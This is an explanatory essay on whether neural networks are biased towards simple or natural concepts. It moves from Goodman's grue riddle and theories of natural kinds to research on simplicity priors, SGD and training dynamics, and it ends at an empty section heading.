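# Do Neural Networks Prefer Simple, Natural Concepts?

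## What makes a concept simple or natural

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples, such as labelled photographs. Training adjusts a large set of numbers in the network, called weights, step by step until the network gives the right answers on those examples. The network then has to answer for inputs outside that set. Countless different rules fit any finite set of examples, and most of them are arbitrary, yet trained networks tend to generalize in ways people find sensible. One common explanation is that networks are biased towards concepts that are simple or natural. Philosophers were disagreeing about what "simple" and "natural" mean decades before large networks existed, and their disagreement affects how anyone could test the explanation.

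A network's function is its complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, including inputs it has not been tried on. Two networks with different weights can have the same function. For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, a concept amounts to a function that assigns yes or no to each input. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the training data. It may come from the network's architecture, the training procedure or the form of the inputs. A learner needs some inductive bias to generalize beyond its examples, so the word "bias" does not imply a fault here.

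### Grue, and grue for a classifier

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published the standard example of a patchwork concept in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. An object does not have to change colour to be grue. A gemmologist who has seen only green emeralds before the date has also seen only grue ones, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. But the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds discovered after the date will be green, while the second predicts that they will be blue.

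David Hume asked in the eighteenth century how anyone could justify induction at all. Goodman asked the narrower question of which generalisations gain support from their instances. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons, although the two inferences have the same form. Goodman called a predicate "projectible" when it is fit for induction, and the puzzle is what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

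*Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) discusses a version of the grue problem, by the philosopher Johannesson, that is already close to machine learning. A device takes whole numbers from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. Someone draws 1,000 inputs at random, records the outputs and finds a function f that fits them all. There is always another function, f*, that agrees with f on those 1,000 inputs and gives the opposite answer on each of the remaining 999,001. If the inputs are photographs and the outputs are "cat" and "not cat", f and f* are two labelling rules that agree on every training example and disagree on every new one. Concepts like f* and grue are gerrymandered, meaning that they fit the examples but group unlike things together by an arbitrary boundary. Both functions fit the data equally well, so a learner that ends up with f has relied on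 something besides the data.

### Why it is not enough to call grue complicated

Green can be given a two-part definition like grue's, although most people at first think only grue is contrived. Goodman showed this by defining a partner term, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of green has two parts and mentions the date. An object is green if someone examines it before the date and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Each language can define the other's terms equally well, so no rule about the form of a definition can favour one language over the other.

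Related objections also fail. *The problem of grue* (Speaks, 2008) goes through several. One is that "grue" is a made-up word, but so is every new scientific term. Another is that its definition mentions a time, but some good inductions concern particular times and places, and one can build a grue-like predicate that mentions neither. Thorn and Schurz do this by describing each object in the sample so exactly that nothing else meets the description, joining the descriptions with "or", and adding any property at all as the last alternative. Everything in the sample satisfies this predicate, so induction would lead us to predict that everything outside the sample does too, and therefore has the added property. A classifier that memorised its training set and answered arbitrarily elsewhere would have a concept of this form.

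It may matter which property the learner perceives directly. Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent, Tamara, whose only working colour sensor reports whether an object is grue. She examines some emeralds, learns that they are all grue, then finds out the date and works out that they must all be green. Thorn and Schurz think she should still expect the remaining emeralds to be green, even though she inferred the colour indirectly. That seems right for Tamara, but a network whose inputs came from such a sensor and left out the date could not recover green at all. What counts as basic for a network therefore depends partly on how its designers encode the inputs.

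### Four replies

Goodman's own reply was that when two hypotheses have equally good records, the one whose predicate is better entrenched, meaning that people have projected it more often, overrides the other. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever. This rule describes how people choose but gives no reason to expect the choice to succeed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, it also makes projectibility depend on the language that people happen to have used. The rule is also hard to apply to a network with random initial weights, which has no history of past projections.

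W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the riddle to an "innate flair that we have for natural kinds". An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because it already treats the circle and the ellipse as alike. Without such a prior spacing of qualities, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different" (quoted in Wikipedia's article *Natural kind*), and no creature could form a habit. This comes close to a definition of inductive bias. In animals, natural selection could have tuned the spacing to the world they live in. Neural networks have no such evolutionary history, so what spacing they start with, and how well it suits the tasks people give them, are empirical questions.

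David Lewis, another American philosopher, argued in the 1980s that the difference between green and grue lies in the properties themselves. On his view, a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, and things that share one really do resemble each other. Other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions linking them to the perfectly natural ones. Green is more natural than grue because its chain is shorter, and a language that starts from grue and bleen is not on a par with ours because its basic terms are less natural. Speaks objects that any appeal to natural properties must explain what distinguishes them from unnatural ones and how anyone could tell. Lewis's theory breaks the symmetry between green and grue by positing a fact about which properties are more natural, but anyone who wants to measure whether a network prefers natural concepts still needs a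 test for that fact.

Thorn and Schurz instead ask which inductions are reliable under two ideal conditions. The first is that sampling is random. The second, which they call domain stability, is that the choice of sample does not change the intrinsic properties of objects. These are properties, such as shape, that depend only on the object itself. Under domain stability, sampling does not affect whether an emerald is green, but whether it is grue still depends on whether someone picked it.

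They simulated induction with samples of 100 from a domain of 10,000 objects, running a million random cases for each possible frequency of a property G. In the worst case, where half the objects had G, its frequency in the sample differed from its frequency in the domain by a little under 0.04 on average. They also tested a grue-like property, which an object has if it is G and in the sample, or not G and outside it. When all or none of the objects were G, the average difference for this property was 0.99. Induction with the grue-like property worked only when about half the objects were G, because swapping G and not-G outside the sample then had little effect on the frequency.

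A defender of grue can object that Thorn and Schurz chose to fix G first and derive the grue-like property from it. They agree that the reverse set-up would make the grue-like property the reliable one. Their case therefore rests on green being intrinsic, which they treat as a matter of common sense and established science. In their view, someone who says that grue is intrinsic instead is mistaken about a fact. Relying on this claim without further argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain why some inductions are good, and they say that they are not trying to refute a sceptic.

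On their view, a concept need not be natural to support induction. In their simulation, induction worked even for sets of objects picked at random, with nothing in common except membership of the set. Naturalness helped only when samples were small. To test this, they scattered 1,000,000 objects around eight prototypes in a space with four quality dimensions and compared two ways of dividing the space into eight categories. One cut it into equal slices along a single dimension, and the other used a standard clustering method to group the sampled objects by overall similarity. At small sample sizes, frequencies within the similarity-based categories carried over from sample to domain more accurately, but the advantage faded as samples grew. The effect was small, and they had built the clusters into their artificial world and supplied the space in which to measure similarity. The result therefore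 supports the conditional claim that natural categories reduce the amount of data a learner needs if objects in the world form clusters and the learner measures similarity along the right dimensions.

### No free lunch

The device with a million inputs is harder for this approach. Thorn and Schurz conclude that neither "agrees with f" nor "agrees with f*" is projectible there, because an observer has to know an object's input number to check it against f, and the list of sampled numbers already distinguishes the sample from everything else. If the recorded outputs are 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, most people would feel sure of the next output. Thorn and Schurz hold that this confidence is warranted only if people bring expectations about what such devices tend to compute, which in machine learning would be called an inductive bias.

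Without any such expectations, an elaborate algorithm does no better on average than one that always answers 0. There are 2 to the power of 999,001 ways to label the unseen inputs, all compatible with the sample. If they are equally likely, any answer a learner gives for an unseen input has a one-half chance of being right, because exactly half of the labelings give that input a 1 and half give it a 0. Whatever a learner gains on some functions it loses on others. For example, a learner that is right on every unseen input when f is the true function is wrong on all of them when f* is. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, known as "no free lunch" theorems.

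This is consistent with the finding that induction succeeds even for random sets, because the two results concern different tasks. In Thorn and Schurz's simulation, the task is to estimate how common one fixed property is. A learner has to predict which unseen inputs have the property, and it chooses its rule after seeing the data. Researchers rely on the easier task, estimation, when they use a test set. Training has already fixed the network's function, so its accuracy on a fresh random sample is a fair guide to its accuracy on further inputs from the same source, but little evidence of its accuracy on inputs from other sources.

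The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, which we need not accept. Nearly all of those labellings look random. If the labellings that come up in practice have more order than that, a learner biased towards the right sort of order can do much better than chance. The theorem rules out a bias that is good for every possible world, but it doesn't determine which bias suits ours.

### Kolmogorov complexity

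An obvious candidate is a bias towards short descriptions, or simplicity bias. The usual formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. For a programming language U it is written

K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U, running p, outputs x.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a concept is the length of the shortest program that computes its labels. No algorithm can calculate K for every object, so experimenters use proxies such as the size of a compressed file.

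The grue problem returns in the choice of U, because a programming language with grue as a primitive gives grue a very short program. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every x. This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for V in U once and put it in front of any program written in V, and vice versa. The constant c is roughly the length of the longer interpreter. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for objects that need millions of bits. But green and grue both have short programs, so c can easily exceed the difference in their lengths, and then the theorem does not determine which is simpler.

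Description length does better with f and f*. Suppose f has a short program, such as "1 for even numbers". Anyone with programs for both f and f* can recover the sample, because it consists of exactly the inputs where the two agree. Specifying a random sample of 1,000 inputs out of 1,000,001 almost always takes about 11,400 bits. So f* needs a long program in any language fixed before the draw, unless that language happened to contain the sample already. This resembles Thorn and Schurz's point that a grue-like concept depends on what ended up in the sample. But the argument applies only to random samples. A date takes only a few bits to state. When every training example comes from before some date, or from one hospital or one camera, a rule that switches at that boundary is only slightly longer, and a preference for short descriptions gives only weak protection against it.

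### Three senses of "natural" and three questions about networks

Writers on these subjects use "natural" for at least three kinds of concept: those with a short description in some stated language, those that match structure in the world, and those that people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) uses the second sense, defining a natural kind as a grouping that reflects how the world is organised rather than human interests. Discussion is easier with a separate word for each sense, so "simple" can refer to concepts with short descriptions, "natural" to those that match the structure of the world, and "human-like" to those that people share.

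Concepts that are simple to compute, concepts that match something real in the world, and human-like concepts are not always the same. Whether a photograph has an even number of dark pixels is simple to compute but corresponds to nothing in the scene. "Cat" picks out a real kind of animal, but nobody has a short program that finds cats from pixels. People long grouped whales with fish, a human-like concept that biology has since abandoned. Some proposals aim to make a concept's match to the world measurable. One criterion is whether the concept occupies a convex region of a similarity space, so that anything between two members is also a member. Another is whether it is a natural latent, a hidden variable that makes the parts of a system independent of each other and that an observer can recover from each part alone.

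Claims about what networks prefer also tend to mix up separate questions, including which functions a network favours and which features it represents. A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use. Suppose a network trains on red circles labelled 1 and blue squares labelled 0, where colour and shape are both features. The first question is about outputs. Among all the networks that training could produce from these examples, how many sort by colour, how many by shape and how many by some patchwork of the two? The second is about the representation, the pattern of internal activations that the network produces for an input. Researchers usually examine it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from those activations. A probe might recover both colour and shape almost perfectly.

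Neither answer shows which feature the network uses on a new input. A researcher can test this by giving the network a blue circle, or by altering the activations that encode colour and checking whether the label changes. If the network labels the blue circle 0, its output follows colour rather than shape on that input, even if a probe can read the shape clearly.

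## Which functions random networks favour

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, so counting the settings that produce each function is one way to find out which functions the network favours. Suppose that, among the settings that label red circles 1 and blue squares 0, a hundred times as many sort by colour as by shape. A setting picked at random from that group would then be a hundred times more likely to sort by colour than by shape. Researchers have estimated such counts for small networks and compared them with the functions that training produces.

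### From weights to functions

A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, use the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the weights and constants, written θ, to the function f_θ that the network then computes. The prior is

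P(f) = the probability that a random draw of θ gives f_θ = f.

It is a prior in the Bayesian sense, because it describes the network before any training data come in.

The test network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 ReLU units and returns 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such lists, about 3 × 10^38. When the weights were drawn at random, the same functions kept turning up. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats. The functions' frequencies closely fitted a formula with no adjustable constants, in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128), or roughly 1/(89r). By that formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. The largest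 sample could cover only about ten of those orders, so the formula is extrapolated to the rarer functions. The results changed little whether the weights came from a bell curve or a uniform distribution, or how widely they varied.

The function that outputs 0 for every input is common because a strongly negative constant in the last unit produces it across a vast range of values of the other parameters. A function with an irregular list of outputs requires many weights to take particular values together.

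A result from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity makes this more general. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for many kinds of input-output map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning is that anyone who knew the architecture could in principle calculate every P(f) and give the most common functions the shortest codes. A function with probability 1/1,024 would get a code of about ten bits. The architecture and the code together describe the function completely, so a function can be common only if it has a short description, provided that the architecture itself takes few bits to describe.

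The evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from the sampling, where every function with a high probability had low complexity. The bound does not prove this bias, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. A map that gave all 2^128 functions an equal share would also satisfy it. The bound also allows some simple functions to be rare. In a larger test, the group drew random weights for a four-layer image network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler, on a complexity measure suited to images.

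### How strong the bias has to be

There are far more complex functions than simple ones. There are 2^K possible programs of K bits, so roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. Half of all functions have the maximum complexity, and only about one in a thousand can be compressed by ten bits or more. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit its data would nearly always get a complex one.

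A prior close to 2^(−K) offsets this growth in the number of functions. There are about a million functions of complexity 20 and about a billion of complexity 30, but each function of complexity 30 is about a thousand times less likely, so the two groups have about the same total probability. Adding up P(f) over all functions of each complexity gives the prior over complexity, P(K), which is then roughly flat. If P(f) falls more slowly than 2^(−K), complex functions have more total probability than simple ones, even though each complex function is less likely than any simple one.

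Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this balance matters. Earlier work had found a bias towards simple functions in networks that generalize well but had no good way of changing it, so some other property might have explained the generalization. The group varied the bias by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, and changing σ_w, the standard deviation of the bell curve from which they drew the initial weights. When σ_w is large, many units sit on the flat parts of tanh and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which physicists call a chaotic regime, and the bias weakens. ReLU networks do not allow the same control, because scaling all their weights mostly rescales the output without changing its sign.

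They again used functions of seven binary inputs, this time with a network of ten 40-unit layers. To estimate the prior, they drew 10^8 sets of weights at each of several values of σ_w from 1 to 8. They estimated K by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts how often a new pattern appears as the list of 128 answers is read from left to right. Common file-compression programs use the same idea. At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat. At σ_w = 8, it heavily favoured complex functions.

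For each target function, they then trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all 64 right, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among the 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) functions that fit the training half. It did no better than guessing on the test half. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 network. The function the σ_w = 1 network reached most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network usually settled on functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch results.

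The σ_w = 8 network was still biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. But the average is only 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions had a probability of around 3 × 10^(−14). There are too many complex functions for a boost of this size to overcome, and training did not correct the imbalance. Finding that a network prefers simple functions is therefore weak evidence that it will generalize well, because the preference must also be steep enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

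A further test approached the same point from the other side. The group imposed a ceiling on complexity and threw away every trained network whose function exceeded it. If the ceiling was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data at all. As it rose above the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error grew in a straight line. Classical learning theory predicts this pattern. For a learner choosing from a set H of functions with m training examples, a standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

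error ≤ (ln|H| − ln δ)/m.

Limiting complexity to K bits leaves about 2^(K+1) functions, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to K. Raising the limit hardly changed the σ_w = 1 network's error, because the network almost never reached the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) also report tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A wider spread of initial weights and more layers, which both push a tanh network towards chaos, again gave worse generalization. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, making the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. Their estimate of P(K) for MNIST, which used a complexity measure suited to images, again shifted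 towards complex functions as σ_w grew. But these systems were too big for them to calculate how likely functions of each complexity were to fit the training data, so the image results show only that the pattern is similar. They also could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1, so the experiments show that weakening the bias harms generalization, but not whether the usual amount of bias is best.

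### Does training draw from the prior?

The standard way to train a large network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the error on them would change with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Nobody trains large networks by drawing random weights until a set happens to fit the data, so a prior over random networks explains the behaviour of trained ones only if SGD reaches functions in roughly the same proportions as random drawing would.

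Bayes' rule gives those proportions. Let S be the training set. For a function that fits S,

P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S),

and for any other function it is zero. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data rule functions out, and the survivors keep their relative odds. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this to predict the complexity of the functions that their Boolean networks would learn from m examples. A function with error rate ε has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of getting all m right. One that is wrong on a tenth of inputs would survive 64 examples about one time in 850. Multiplying this survival chance, taken from the most accurate functions at each level of complexity, by P(K) gave a prediction without any training. It matched the main trends in what SGD found, for both the σ_w = 1 and the σ_w = 8 networks.

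Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often SGD and random drawing produce each function. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopped each one as soon as it fitted the training set, and recorded how it labelled a fixed test set. They counted two networks as having the same function if they labelled the test set identically. To estimate each function's probability under random drawing, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the exact distribution of outputs for randomly drawn networks of infinite width. Some functions that fitted the data were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others. SGD almost always found one of the most probable functions, and within that small group, how often it found each function still correlated closely with the function's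 probability under random drawing. The agreement held across several architectures and variants of SGD, and for images, film reviews and radar data. Batch size and choice of optimiser made measurable but smaller differences.

They conclude that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias. Their argument is weakest where it uses a Gaussian process to approximate the random networks they could not sample directly. A real network has finite width, and its internal features change during training in ways that an infinitely wide network does not capture.

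Other researchers have sampled finite networks directly, but their results conflict, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Peleg and Hein (2024) drew weights at random until the network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation with much larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the data generalized about as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they studied training-set sizes between those used in the two studies.

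They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. A network with 75,958 such weights has far too many settings to check one by one. Their algorithm instead moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time, with a growing penalty on combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The penalty each combination needs before the visits even out shows how many settings have that combination. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest of their three networks. The figure for random weights is the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training images perfectly. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the number of errors with random weights for each error with gradient descent.

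| Images | Training examples | Random weights | Gradient descent | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

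With ten classes, guessing would score 10 per cent. Random weights that fit only 30 images score about three times that, so part of the ability to generalize comes from the architecture alone. But gradient descent did better in every comparison, across three networks, two datasets and three sizes of training set. Pakman and colleagues stress that its lead in percentage points generally narrows as data grow, which they think reconciles the earlier results. The ratio of errors makes that less clear. Random weights do catch up on clothing, but on digits the gap in points shrinks partly because both methods have few errors left to remove, and gradient descent's relative lead grows. Binary weights and 600 images are also far from ordinary practice. The prior probably narrows the range of likely functions enormously, and training seems to add a preference of its own among those that remain.

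### Do trained networks remember where they started?

The argument from random networks also seems to require that the bias in the initial weights survives training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and checking whether it affected accuracy after training. With plain SGD and a low learning rate (small steps), it did. Every network got more than 99.5 per cent of the training images right, but average test accuracy was 85.0 per cent at the smallest σ_w and 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

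The gap fell to 4 or 5 points with Adam and two other optimisers that adapt the size or direction of their steps. It vanished under a standard recipe that takes larger steps, shrinks the weights steadily towards zero, and adds randomly altered copies of the images. That recipe also gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2 per cent. Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that training imposes matters much more in practice than the one present at initialization.

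This is a serious challenge to any account that infers a trained network's preferences directly from its initial weights. It is a weaker challenge to accounts based on the parameter-function map, because training can erase every trace of the initial scale without changing which settings of the weights give which function, or how many settings give each function. A procedure that sampled thoroughly from the weights that fit the data would also end up independent of its starting point, so this independence alone is not evidence against sampling. But it does mean that the relevant prior is over the weights that training tends to reach, which depend on the pull towards zero and the step size as well as on the initial draw.

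Another complication is that these networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Changing σ_w multiplies the initial weights, which in a normalized layer has little effect on the function the network computes at the start but a large effect on how far a step of a given size moves that function. Some of the 26-point gap may therefore come from networks that learned too little from each step, rather than from a different prior over functions. The Boolean experiments give clearer evidence on this point because σ_w demonstrably changed the prior there, but they are much further from practice.

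### Simple in which language?

All the Boolean results rely on an estimate of complexity that depends on the order of the inputs. Lempel-Ziv complexity is measured on a function's list of 128 answers, one for each possible input. In ordinary binary counting order, the function "answer 1 if the first bit is 1" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. If the inputs are shuffled into an arbitrary order, the same function gives a list that looks random. Its measured complexity is then much higher, although its prior probability is unchanged. Grue raises a similar problem, because its simplicity depends on the terms used to describe it.

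The invariance theorem doesn't help at this scale because, for realistic languages, its constant is much larger than the 128 bits needed to write out any of these functions in full.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses an ideal prior that gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can produce, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues suggest that there may be links between it and their own prior. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects more generally that any predictor favours short descriptions on some measure, so treating the Lempel-Ziv prior as a proxy for Solomonoff's "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". For any network, one can define a function's complexity K as −log₂ P(f), which makes P(f) = 2^(−K) true by definition.

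The objection refutes the idea that networks have found the one true measure of simplicity, but the experiments are still informative, because nobody designed Lempel-Ziv complexity to fit neural networks and the results could have come out otherwise. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that a function's probability correlated with the length of its shortest logical formula and with two measures of sensitivity, which is how readily the answer changes when an input changes. These measures overlap but are not the same. Parity, the function that answers 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, takes one line of code to compute, but it is as sensitive as a function can be, because changing any single input flips the answer. The claim that networks favour "simple" functions therefore makes no definite prediction about parity until someone specifies the measure.

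The choice of activation function shows the same thing in practice. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned an activation function for each task. They repeatedly trained a new network with a candidate function, then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples, so a smooth function counts as simple.

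Searching for better activation functions barely improved image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a smoothed ReLU much like one already in wide use. Learned activation functions were clearly better when the network had to output the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten labels. A 3 and an 8 look alike but are five apart in value, so the right function has abrupt jumps, and the networks with learned activation functions computed more complex functions. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, where a change from Saturday to Sunday may matter a great deal, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets.

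Teney and colleagues used small networks, and their search optimised accuracy on held-out data, which should produce some improvement. But that would not explain why the search helped so much on some tasks and so little on others. Their results suggest that ReLU suits image classification partly because researchers chose their network designs by trial and error on that task. They also found models of equal complexity that differed in accuracy, so a single measure of simplicity does not fully describe an architecture's bias.

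Their arithmetic tasks show that whether a function counts as simple depends on the measure. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 27. ReLU networks learned this slowly or not at all, while networks with a learned activation function learned it about ten times faster. Across 22 such tasks, one shared activation function reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for ReLU. Teney and colleagues describe the ReLU networks as held back by a bias towards simplicity, but a very short program can compute the remainder function. It is complex only when measured by smoothness, because its output repeatedly rises and drops back. The activation function that the search found for it resembled a sine wave, which makes repeating patterns easier to express, much as a new primitive in a programming language shortens every program that uses it.

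## The order in which training learns features

Training seems to add its own bias to the prior over functions, and part of that bias may come from timing. Gradient descent fits some patterns in the data much sooner than others. Each pattern it fits reduces the error, which leaves less error to drive the learning of other patterns.

### A network with an exact solution

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no activation functions. Its layers multiply into a single matrix, so a network that applies U and then V computes the same function as the matrix W = VU. The extra layer adds no new functions, but it changes the order in which training learns features.

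Suppose a network has to output the properties of a living thing given its name, as in an example from a well-known analysis by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. Robins, trout, pines and daisies all grow. Robins and trout move, while pines and daisies have roots. Robins also fly, trout swim, pines have bark and daisies have petals. These facts form a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each of the seven properties and a column for each of the four living things. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, splits the table into independent patterns, each with a singular value s that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The average of all four things has s = √7, about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has s = √3, about 1.73. The contrasts between robin and trout and between pine and daisy each have s = 1.

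Let a be the strength with which the network expresses one of these patterns. If the weights start very small and line up with the patterns, each strength follows its own equation:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is the remaining error. The factor a appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the size of the other layer, so while both are small neither can grow quickly. The strength grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at s. It reaches s/2 at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), where a₀ is the starting strength. If a₀ is 0.001, the halfway times are 1.49 for the average, 2.15 for animals against plants and 3.45 for the two finer contrasts. When the network is halfway to separating animals from plants, it is only 7 per cent of the way to separating robins from trout.

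Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) give the general result in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that gradient descent from small initial weights learns the patterns one at a time, from the largest singular value s to the smallest, with a wait for each roughly proportional to 1/s. Depth causes the order in the robin example. With a single layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and the network would reach the halfway point for every pattern at the same time, t = 0.69.

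"Simple" here refers to rank, the number of patterns the network uses, which increases one at a time. Rank is a different measure from description length, and the order in which the network learns patterns depends on the data's encoding. Recording bark as 10 instead of 1 would change only the units of the data, but the largest singular value would then belong to a pattern almost entirely about pines, and the network would learn about bark before it learned that animals move.

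### Plateaus and drops

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero even though the error is lower in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. In a deep linear network, all the weights are zero at one saddle point, and the network expresses only the strongest pattern at another. Gradient descent from small weights passes close to one saddle point after another and slows down near each, so the training error stays level for a while, drops, and levels off again. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

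Something similar happens in a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text. Dragutinović and colleagues build on an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of linear attention, a simplified form that allows exact calculation. Gradient descent trains one head at a time while the others stay near zero. The wait for head j is proportional to 1/(λ_j² ε_j), where λ_j is the strength of one direction in the inputs and ε_j is the head's initial size. Doubling λ_j cuts the wait to a quarter, and halving ε_j doubles it. The order therefore depends partly on the random initial weights, especially when two directions are similar in strength.

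### Very wide networks and smooth functions

Very wide networks can learn without these plateaus. Each weight has to move so little that the output changes almost in proportion to the weights. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues described training in this limit with the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = the sum over all weights θ_i of ∂f(x)/∂θ_i × ∂f(x′)/∂θ_i

The kernel measures how far a training step that corrects the output on x′ also moves the output on x. In an infinitely wide network, K stays fixed throughout training, as Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. If e is the list of errors on the training examples and the loss is squared error, then

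de/dt = −Ke.

We can split e into components along the eigenvectors of K, the directions that K only stretches or shrinks. These components do not affect each other, and one with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt). A component with eigenvalue 1 falls to 1 per cent of its initial size by about t = 4.6, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 takes until about t = 460. Both start shrinking immediately, unlike the patterns in the deep linear network. The eigenvalues depend only on the inputs and the initial network, whereas the singular values in the robin example also depend on the labels.

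For common architectures and inputs, the components with large eigenvalues vary slowly from one input to the next, and those with small eigenvalues vary quickly. If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, the network fits the wave first, a tendency called spectral bias. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise two studies that found a similar order in ordinary networks. Rahaman and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which splits a function into waves, and found that networks learn the low-frequency parts early. Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier accounts for most of what a network gains early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later.

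Spectral bias predicts that a network should learn parity very late, despite its short program, because parity's answer flips whenever any one input changes. "Frequency" here describes how a function changes across inputs, not fine detail within a picture, though the two can go together. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, smoothed the activation function in a model that matches images to captions. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), its sensitivity to fine detail was 1.33 instead of 2.06, while its sensitivity to coarse structure barely changed. But this compares finished models, so it provides little evidence about the order in which they learned features.

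### When the general rule comes second

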